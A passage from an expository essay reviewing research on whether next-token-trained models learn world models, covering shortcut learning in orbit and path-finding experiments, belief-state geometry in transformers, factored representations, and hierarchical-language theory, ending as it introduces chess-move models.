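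The random walks helped because they visit streets and turns that a sensible driver would avoid. They also made up the largest training set, with 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest routes. But size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The set with varied traffic had 1.7 billion tokens, and the model trained on it was the same size as the random-walk model, yet it did no better than the model trained on the shortest routes.

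The same paper reports a similar gap in general language models. GPT-4, one of the strongest models in 2024, solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about what could follow often differed between the two sets, and it scored only 0.21 on compression.

### Simulated orbits and the law of gravity

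A model's predictions on its original task may not reveal what it has learned, so *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how it learns a new task from a few examples. Many rules can fit those examples, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn. If pretraining has organised the inputs by their underlying state, the model should apply what it learns from one input to others with the same state.

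Their method, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow when there are finitely many states. The experimenters label each state 0 or 1 at random, train the model further on 100 sequences with these labels, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this 100 times with new labels, starting from the same pretrained model. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and let $m_D(x)$ be the prediction after further training on dataset $D$. Two quantities matter:

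$$R=P\left[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\right]$$

$$S=1-P\left[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right]$$

$R$ is high if sequences in the same state get the same prediction, and $S$ is high if sequences in different states often get different ones. A model that always answers 0 has a perfect $R$ but an $S$ of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores they publish so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

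They tried this on a simple world, a line of up to five positions. The text consists of the moves "left", "right" and "stay", and the only rule is that nobody can step off either end. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal, but the pretrained transformer scored only 0.48 for $R$ and 0.68 for $S$. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.27 and 0.74, so pretraining helped it treat sequences in the same state alike but did not help it separate different states. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The scores were high for short lines and fell as positions were added.

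One reason may be that the three middle positions all allow the same three moves, so grouping them does not make predictions of the very next token worse. The networks separated positions less well when their legal moves were the same, though for the transformer the gap was modest, at 0.63 compared with 0.71. An ideal predictor would still have to keep the middle positions apart, because the distance to each end affects which moves are legal later.

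The main experiment used planets. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote down the positions of the planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It did this extremely well on systems it hadn't seen, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

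Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and on the distance $r$ between them:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

If the transformer predicted orbits by using this law, it should learn quickly from examples of forces. The experimenters first trained it on 1% of the force vectors in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was

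$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't contain the distance at all. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that averages the closest known cases. From its predictions, the formula search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The broader inductive bias probe agreed with these results. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

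I would not read much into the formulas themselves, since a search for a formula will return something even for poor predictions.

 The poor force predictions behind them are the real finding.

The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the orbits contain almost no information about planets' masses, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass. This makes the test harder. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by scaling the force vectors within each solar system, and in the formula experiment they gave the model two force values from every test system. They also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Even with these changes, the search found no sensible law.

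They also ran a small test on three general models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the orbits of five solar systems with ten force values per system, without being told that these were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The test adds little to the case about pretraining, because it was so small and because developers had trained all three models well beyond next-token prediction.

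### Kepler or Newton

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the experimenters set up the training.

The orbit model received coordinates as tokens rather than numbers. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each with its own token and vector. These vectors start out random, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its token's vector had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that represents positions this imprecisely will have difficulty computing a distance, and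 even more difficulty computing a force that depends on the distance squared.

In a simpler one-dimensional task, they measured how the error in this learned map depends on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

With ten times as many bins, the network would need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers. This created a new problem, because small errors grew as the network fed its own predictions back in, and planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. It now predicted orbits better than the versions with bins, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. That changed when they limited how many earlier positions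 it could see:

| Positions visible | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to do what Kepler did, which is to fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it. With two positions, it seems to compute the force as Newton would. The reason is visible in the equation for a short time step $\Delta t$:

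$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To correct that line, the network needs the acceleration $\mathbf a_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

A transformer can come to represent forces by learning to predict positions, but the experimenters had to build in the knowledge that two positions are enough to predict the next. Longer contexts gave better predictions, so a developer who cared only about the loss would have chosen the network that fits ellipses. The task was also easier than the original because every sun had the same mass. When the masses differ, as they did in the earlier data, two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from linear probes. It doesn't show whether the network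 would apply the force to a new problem.

Their result also raises a question about what counts as a shortcut. An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of any single planet around a fixed sun, and its shape is a latent variable. The simulations of Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, so Kepler's laws were enough to describe the data. A network that fitted ellipses would have learned the right rule for its training data but would still fail a test for Newton's law. Its predictions would go wrong if a second large body disturbed the orbit, because predicting that motion requires the force law.

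### A plan that training never finds

In the orbit and taxi experiments, the shortcut already achieved a very low loss. Training can also fail to find a general rule that the network could represent and that would clearly lower the loss. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a simple path-finding puzzle.

Picture several separate paths leading out from one starting point, like the arms of a star. Numbers label the points, and the model receives a shuffled list of the links between them:

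9→4, 7→5, 1→8, 7→3, 5→1, 3→9

The start is 7 and the goal is 8. The model has to write the path from start to goal, which is 7, 5, 1, 8. A person can solve this easily by working backwards from 8 to 1 to 5 to 7.

Next-token training always gives the model the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. It goes wrong here as follows:

1. To predict the 1 after "7, 5", the model only has to look up the link that begins with 5. The 8 after the 1 is just as easy. Neither step requires any attention to the goal.
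2. The model soon learns this lookup rule, and these tokens then contribute almost nothing to the loss.
3. The only hard token left is the 5 after the 7, because two links begin with 7. Predicting it means tracing the whole path in advance, which takes several lookups in a row.
4. A partly correct chain of lookups usually gives the wrong answer, so learning one more lookup brings no improvement until the model has learned them all. The model ends up guessing.

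With two arms, guessing adds one bit of loss per puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup rule a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

The experimenters trained two sizes of GPT-style transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different design, on 200,000 puzzles. All the models learned to reproduce the training answers, but their accuracy was only about $1/d$ on new puzzles of exactly the same shape, where $d$ is the number of arms. To confirm the explanation, the experimenters supplied a random first step. In most settings, the models then followed that arm almost perfectly, wherever it led. When the experimenters had the models write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle, because every step was now a simple lookup.

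This objection differs from a well-known one by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun argues that a model that generates one token at a time will move further from a correct answer as its errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing an error. But Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a system could check its work and go back to fix mistakes, so long as its individual predictions are good. In the path puzzle, the first prediction is a guess, and checking can't recover a plan the model never learned.

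The failure is striking, but it depends on how the task is set up. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) shows that models can learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing if the experimenter changes the setup. Nagarajan's *FAQ* on the original paper concedes that the dramatic result requires paths that don't branch, which isn't true of language. In ordinary text, the previous word rarely determines the next one, so a simple lookup can't account for everything after the first step.

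Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A writer may decide on the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but a model that has already read the conflict and backstory can predict the resolution without learning to plan. They note that this conjecture would be hard to test.

### Changing the objective

If the correct earlier tokens make the shortcut possible, hiding them should remove it. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the whole path from the list of links. In most cases this was too hard for the model to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs it solved new puzzles, including the first step. It learned the later points on the path first, which suggests it was working backwards from the goal.

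A milder remedy is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens from each position. Zhong, Liao and colleagues tested whether this makes a model represent histories that lead to the same state more similarly (*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, 2026). They trained small transformers to navigate a street network and compared the internal vectors for routes with the same next position and the same goal. Their similarity averaged 0.22 with next-token training and 0.32 when the model predicted four tokens at once, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

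Multi-token prediction can also create new shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues show this with two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, training a model to predict two steps ahead strengthened the link from A to D, a step that never occurs in the data. To reduce such shortcuts, they add a penalty when the state the model predicts for a later step differs from the state it reaches. This raised the similarity to 0.38, and they report fewer illegal shortcuts.

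Next-latent prediction puts internal states at the centre of the training. In Teoh, Tomar and colleagues' *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a small extra network receives the model's current final vector $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and has to predict the next final vector:

$$(h_t,\,x_{t+1})\;\longrightarrow\;h_{t+1}$$

Training penalises errors in both this prediction and the next-token prediction. An ordinary transformer doesn't need to keep all the relevant information in its current vector, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens when needed. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model meets both objectives perfectly, its current vector contains all the information from earlier tokens that is relevant to predicting later ones. They report gains over next-token training in world modelling, reasoning, planning and language modelling.

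The theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same corner get the same vector, because a vector that stored the entire route would also contain everything relevant and could satisfy both objectives. Limited space in the vector may favour shorter summaries, but that has to be tested empirically.

Sometimes changing the training text is enough to make a model learn a general rule instead of a shortcut. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey simple laws, such as "right" undoing "left". They held out 5% of the transitions, all of which a learner could infer from the law and the other transitions. Models that saw every intermediate state during training did no better than chance on the held-out transitions, except in a trivial world where two actions were identical. When the experimenters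 hid the intermediate states, so that the models had to combine actions internally, accuracy averaged 96% for three kinds of law. Models trained either way failed on a fourth kind, in which repeating an action eventually leads back to the start.

Detkov and Thomson further trained pretrained language models on facts about 512 renamed people, always with next-token prediction. Some models saw sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", while others saw sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" alongside single facts. The second group answered 73% of held-out questions about grandparents correctly, compared with about 1% for the first. Even the second group didn't learn to infer that if Ines is Dana's parent, Dana is Ines's child.

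This complicates the conclusion that next-token prediction is at fault. Both versions used the same objective, and only the wording determined whether the model had to combine facts. Ordinary writing often leaves out intermediate steps, so pretraining already provides some of the pressure to combine facts that the artificial tasks lacked. But nobody selects web text to provide that pressure evenly, so a model may learn to combine facts in one domain and only store them in another.

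### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from rules to how networks are organised internally. They studied tiny networks that draw a picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

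The bred and trained networks produced practically identical pictures but computed them differently. Changing one weight in a bred network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth was open, while similar changes in a trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internal structure a fractured entangled representation, because these networks compute one feature in several disconnected pieces and mix unrelated features together. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which would make them worse at generalising and at continuing to learn.

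This is still a hypothesis for language models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth separately, but a language model is trained on the same concept in millions of contexts.

LeCun goes further and concludes from the limits of token prediction that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn largely from video and other sensory data and predict abstract representations of what comes next. Next-latent prediction uses part of this idea but keeps text and the next-token objective.

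### How far the failures generalise

Defenders of language models can reply that these experiments used unusually narrow data. Training only on shortest routes does little to make a model learn about streets that those routes avoid, and the model trained on random walks did far better. General text describes the same things in many ways, in maps, stories and arguments, so a shortcut that works in one kind of text will often fail in another. This reply is strong for subjects that people write about a lot, but weaker for rare subjects, where the available text may be as one-sided as the shortest routes.

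Larger scale probably helps, but the following results don't suggest that it removes shortcuts by itself. The orbit model had 109 million weights, far fewer than current language models, but it had only one task. An 89-million-weight network also has ample room for a map with fewer than 10,000 streets. Extra capacity can even make it easier to store cases separately. When Detkov and Thomson scaled up their models and training, those that saw every intermediate state still failed. Wen and colleagues found that general and shallow answers alternated during pretraining even in OLMo3-32B, a much larger model.

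Human knowledge is piecemeal too. Many people think Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. Kepler predicted the planets' motions well without a law of gravity, so he would have failed a test that asked for forces. We don't conclude from such failures that people have no model of the world, so we shouldn't conclude it about a network that fails in similar ways. This argument answers anyone who demands a single, perfectly consistent world model, but it doesn't excuse every failure, such as being unable to get around a closed street, which a taxi driver with a distorted picture of Manhattan can usually do.

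## What theory says an accurate predictor must represent

The taxi models almost always chose a legal turn without having a consistent map of Manhattan, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a model of the domain. But if a predictor reaches the lowest possible loss, mathematicians can prove which facts about the past its predictions must reflect. Researchers have used these proofs to work out what structure to look for inside trained networks, and have found it in several small experiments.

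### Sufficient statistics and belief states

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it repeatedly, and writes down H or T each time. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The choice of coin is a latent variable because it never appears in the text.

After one H, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is the first coin:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

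The next toss is then heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first coin produces the history HHT with probability 0.081 and the second with probability 0.009. The ratio is again 9 to 1, so the belief in the first coin is still 0.9 and the next toss is heads with probability 0.82. All later predictions also match, so a predictor can use the same state for both histories.

Each H multiplies the odds on the first coin by 9 and each T divides them by 9, so all that matters is the number of heads minus the number of tails. A quantity with this property is a **sufficient statistic**. Formally, it is a function $S$ of the past such that

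$$P(\text{future}\mid\text{past})=P(\text{future}\mid S(\text{past}))$$

The complete list of tosses also meets this definition, so sufficiency alone doesn't imply abstraction. Minimal sufficient statistics merge all histories that give the same probabilities to every possible future. The compression test uses the same Myhill-Nerode idea, but with a yes or no for each continuation instead of a probability.

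The coin stays the same throughout, but many latent variables change as the text goes on. A **belief state** is the list $\eta$ of probabilities that an ideal observer gives to the possible hidden states after reading the text so far. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in hidden state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. Reading $x$ changes the belief state to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

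where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of $x$, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one. For the coins, $T^{(H)}$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.45, 0.05), and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.9, 0.1).

A predictor that merged the histories H and T would have to give heads a probability of 0.5 after both. Its expected loss on the next toss would be 1 bit, compared with 0.68 bits for a predictor that distinguishes them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that, in general, the extra loss from merging histories is the average divergence between the correct prediction for each history and the best single prediction for the merged state. A perfect predictor therefore can't merge histories whose correct predictions differ.

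This argument does not apply to some latent variables. If someone painted the coins red or blue at random, and the colour affected neither the tosses nor anything anyone wrote, the belief about it would stay at 0.5, and no amount of training on the text could reveal the colour. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out that, for any given process, infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same text. They expect a model to represent the simplest of these mechanisms.

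### A fractal inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues turned the theory of belief states into a prediction about the geometry of activations. One of their processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to one of the other two. The process then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The update rule gives these beliefs:

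| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AB | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The order of the letters matters here because the state may change between letters. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one of the three states. Reading a letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. Reading many letters produces copies within copies, so the possible belief states form a fractal.

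They trained a small transformer on these letters, with four layers and activation vectors of 64 numbers. For every possible input of up to ten letters, they computed the ideal observer's belief state and then fitted a linear map

$$b\approx Wa+c$$

from the final-layer activations $a$ to the beliefs $b$. The projected activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have produced the shape on its own.

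For Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state, so the fractal might only reflect the model's output. Their other process, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this problem because different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next bit. It repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't change the odds for the second, but it helps determine the third, so a perfect predictor has to use it later.

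An observer who starts reading in the middle of a cycle must also work out where the cycle begins, which leads to 36 belief states. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between these belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31). The full geometry appeared only when the experimenters combined the activations of all the layers.

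These results pass the probe test, but the paper doesn't include an intervention test. Another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted this process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The theorem alone therefore doesn't imply the linear geometry, though training tends to produce it.

What can be proved also depends on the architecture. To predict perfectly, a recurrent network such as an LSTM provably must keep all information relevant to the whole future in its running summary. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it is only a plausible hypothesis that its layers at the current position contain all this information.

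*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (Brenner, Knösche and Scherf, 2026) compared transformers and recurrent networks on random walks that had to reach a fixed point on a grid after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time are a sufficient statistic for the rest of the walk, but predicting only the next step takes less information. In the transformers, a linear probe could read position and time after the first attention step, and later layers turned these into probabilities for the next step. The recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss but had no separate stage for position, although they must have tracked it in some form.

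### Why features useless for the next token still form

Training scores a model on one token at a time, so it may seem odd that the model represents anything the next token doesn't depend on. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by following the error signal backwards through the network. They call a feature useless at some point in a text if an optimal predictor of the very next token could do without it. Such a feature can still form in two ways:

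- **Pre-caching.** Attention lets later positions read earlier activations. An error at position 50 can therefore change how the model computes its activations at position 5, so that they contain what position 50 needs.
- **Circuit sharing.** A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps with predictions at position 50, the weights that compute it there may also compute it at position 5, where it doesn't help.

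One of their artificial tasks shows why pre-caching matters. The first half of each text consists of random letters, and the second half consists of whichever letters most often followed an "A" in the first half. Noting that the previous letter was an "A" doesn't help predict the next random letter. But to solve the task, the first layer has to mark the letters that follow an "A" so that the second layer can compare how often each occurs. When the experimenters blocked the error signal from later positions to earlier activations, the two-layer transformer couldn't learn the task at all.

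They also measured how much each kind of signal contributed to a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. For squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, the 95% interval for the direct signal ran from −4.7 to 2.7, so it may have contributed nothing. The intervals for the two indirect signals, pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9), were entirely positive, so the network does learn about these squares, but possibly only from those signals. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that networks separate states less well when the same next tokens are legal in both.

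The language experiments used tiny models trained on simple children's stories. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before. Simple grammar seems to help predict the next word often enough for a model to learn it directly. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far the story had progressed.

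Results from Gemma 2 2B count against interpreting pre-caching as planning. The experimenters removed individual features and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features with relatively large effects on later predictions contributed less than others to a linear readout of future tokens. A model may therefore carry information about coming words mainly because those words depend on the same things as the next word.

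### Keeping many beliefs apart

The text of a novel depends on the characters, the place, the tense, the author's habits and much else. If each of $N$ hidden factors has three possible states, assigning a probability to every combination takes $3^N-1$ numbers. With ten factors that is 59,048, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical activation vector. Separate beliefs about each factor take only $2N$ numbers, or 20 for ten factors.

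Keeping a separate belief about each factor loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning here that reading a token never makes beliefs about different factors depend on each other. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested what a transformer does in this case. They ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The model received only the token's number, with no indication that it had five parts. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would vary in 10 in total.

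After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations. By the same measure, separate beliefs need 10 dimensions and a joint belief needs 135. A wider network with 480 numbers per vector, enough for the full joint belief, gave similar results. The subspaces representing different factors were nearly at right angles. Even the vectors for single tokens, before any attention step, reflected the five hidden factors.

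The experimenters then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs about each factor inaccurate. If a token looks very unlikely given one factor, it is probably noise and should count for less as evidence about the other four, but separate beliefs can't record that link. Even so, at every noise level tested, the models were using about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavier noise, the models later added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

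Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards splitting the world into parts. The bias may be more general. Separate beliefs provide much of the improvement in loss while using few dimensions, and training may first find the large improvement that needs the fewest dimensions.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to hidden processes that respond to each other. It defines an agent as a small machine with a memory that turns inputs into outputs by probabilistic rules. When two agents exchange outputs and the text records both sides, an observer's initially separable beliefs about them stay separable. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent from a trained transformer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

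This study also includes the intervention test missing in 2024. The experimenters replaced the part of the activations that represented one agent with a belief from a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the old predictions and those an ideal observer would make with the new belief. But such replacements didn't work well for some other processes.

Leaving things out of the text can make prediction harder by increasing what the predictor must track. In one test, the ideal beliefs varied in 8 dimensions when both agents' outputs were visible and in about 22 when one agent's outputs were hidden, because the observer then had to keep track of combinations. The transformers also used more dimensions in the hidden case, an average of 27 compared with 16. Real writing leaves out most of what happens, so the neat separation in these experiments may be the exception. Ehrlich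 and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be described as agents in feedback, so finding separate "agents" inside a model wouldn't show that separate agents produced its data.

### Nested categories and the data they need

In language, words form phrases and phrases form sentences. The random hierarchy model is a simple artificial version of this structure, in which researchers can calculate what there is to learn. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) used the model to study learning by prediction. The model's parameters are the number of levels $L$, symbols per level $v$, rules per symbol $m$, and parts per rule $s$.

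A text starts as one symbol at the top level. The program randomly picks one of that symbol's $m$ rules and uses it to replace the symbol with $s$ symbols from the level below. It replaces each of those in the same way, continuing until it reaches the tokens. Suppose the symbol *a* can become "3 7" or "5 5". No other symbol can become either pair, so each pair identifies *a*. The two pairs are also interchangeable wherever *a* can occur, much like "oculist" and "eye-doctor".

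A learner can use this to recover the categories from text. Because "3 7" and "5 5" come from the same symbol, they have the same correlations with tokens elsewhere in the text. The learner can group them as one category, rewrite the text in terms of such categories, and repeat the process one level higher. In effect, it applies the distributional hypothesis at every level. Each new level lets it approximate the next-token probabilities better, so the theory predicts the loss falls in steps.

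By a rough calculation, each higher level takes about $m^2$ times as much data to learn. Each layer of random rules weakens the link between a category and the tokens below it by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. Two distant parts of a text are correlated only through a common ancestor, and moving that ancestor up one level adds a layer of rules on both sides, so the correlation shrinks by a factor of about $m$. The random error in a count shrinks only with the square root of the number of texts, so detecting the weaker correlation takes about $m^2$ times as many texts.

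For $s=2$, $m=4$ and $v=16$, this compares with a lookup table as follows:

| Level | Tokens in a block | Different blocks to list | Data needed, relative to the first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 262,144 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | about 17 billion | 4,096 |

A model trained on too little text will therefore represent the small, local categories but not the larger ones. In word vectors the order is reversed, and broad categories such as "plant" and "animal" appear first, but that hierarchy is made of kinds (an owl is a kind of bird) rather than parts (a phrase is part of a sentence).

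*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) has the learner predict only the last token of each text, as earlier work did, to keep the mathematics manageable. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers prediction at every position. The best possible predictor uses an algorithm called belief propagation, which first works upwards, combining the tokens read so far into beliefs about larger and larger categories, and then works downwards from these to the next token. With four levels, this takes seven steps.

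They assume that successive layers of a transformer carry the results of successive steps. If so, the middle layers should contain the most abstract beliefs, along with lower-level details that later layers will need. To test this theory, they created pairs of artificial languages with the same higher-level rules but different lower-level rules and tokens. In eight-layer transformers, the representations of a text and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, roughly as they had predicted. The same happened when they trained a separate transformer on each language.

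However, representations of two languages can have similar shapes without sharing coordinates. A linear probe trained to read a shared category in one language failed in the other unless the training data included enough texts that mixed the two. Another prediction held in the pretrained models Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Subtracting from each layer whatever can be predicted linearly from the previous layer made the representations of English sentences and their Polish or Romanian translations more similar in most layers. This supports the theory's account of where abstract information enters, but it doesn't identify beliefs about particular categories in those models.

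### Recovering concepts up to a linear map

In artificial languages, researchers know the hidden categories because they chose them. For ordinary text, they would like a guarantee that prediction recovers the concepts behind it. Results of this kind are called identifiability theorems. One in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) states that, under its assumptions, the representation $h(x)$ of a text $x$ is approximately a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of the concepts $c$ given that text:

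$$h(x)\approx A\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

In the coin example, the concept is which coin it is, and after one H the log-probabilities of the two coins are log 0.9 and log 0.1. A linear probe can find such information, which would help explain why simple probes often succeed.

The theorem assumes that hidden concepts generate the text, and its approximation gets better as the text comes closer to determining them. The approximation should be looser for a concept that a text only hints at, such as a writer's unstated motive. *I Predict Therefore I Am* supports the result with simulations on binary data that vary the number of concepts and how they depend on each other. For real language models, it can test only some of the theorem's consequences, because nobody can list all the concepts behind real text.

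The matrix $A$ is also a serious limitation. Suppose $a$ measures the evidence that a text is in the past tense, and $b$ the evidence that it is in French. A model could store $a$ and $b$, or it could store $a+b$ and $a-b$, which contain the same information. Hong shows that prediction loss can't distinguish between such cases. If we multiply the activation vector $h$ by any invertible matrix $G$, and multiply the unembedding matrix $U$ by its inverse, the output stays the same:

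$$(UG^{-1})(Gh)=Uh$$

If individual directions in a model correspond to human concepts, something besides the loss, such as how training proceeds, must explain why. The separate subspaces for different factors suggest that training does favor some representations for reasons other than the loss.

A linear map also can't help if the predictor uses different categories from ours. The theorem starts with a set of concepts and shows that a model recovers information about them, but it doesn't show that people would recognise those concepts. A predictor needs distinctions that affect later text, and these may group things differently from familiar categories. For predicting text, "words that people often misspell" could be a more useful category than "mammal".

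### From optimal predictors to trained ones

Most of these theorems describe a predictor that has reached the lowest possible loss. Real models at best come close, and a model with a low average loss can still make large errors on rare tokens, such as the culprit's name in the detective novel.

A perfect score in training also doesn't determine what a model does with texts outside the training data. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested this with 45 transformers of 4,051 weights each. The training text consisted of groups of three symbols in random order: a "parent" and two "children", each with a plus or minus value. The children matched the parent's value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the group used.

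With a probability of 0.9, the arithmetic is the same as for the coins. One "plus" child gives a 0.9 probability that the parent is plus. Two "plus" children raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988, and two that disagree cancel out. For one of the alphabets, the experimenters never trained the model to predict the parent after both children, so the loss didn't determine what it should do there.

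The models still did fairly well in this case, with an error about ten times their average but far below that of a random baseline. Mohammadpour and Franke attribute this to the vectors for the symbols, which arranged parents, children and values similarly in all three alphabets. The computation that added up evidence in the other two could therefore also work in the third. When the researchers changed the internal belief about the parent, the predictions shifted as Bayes' rule requires. The theory of optimal prediction would have been equally compatible with the models failing.

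## Chess and Othello models trained only on moves

People play board games and write the moves down, so game records are closer to ordinary text than the artificial symbols in the experiments above. The model gets only the moves, so the board is hidden from it, but researchers can compute the board exactly because the rules and starting position are fixed. They can then compare the model's activations with the true board, check every predicted move against the rules, and generate legal games that people would be unlikely to play.

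### Asking a chess model where a piece can go

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 good-quality chess games. They wrote each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. Each square is one token, and the notation doesn't name the piece unless a pawn promotes.

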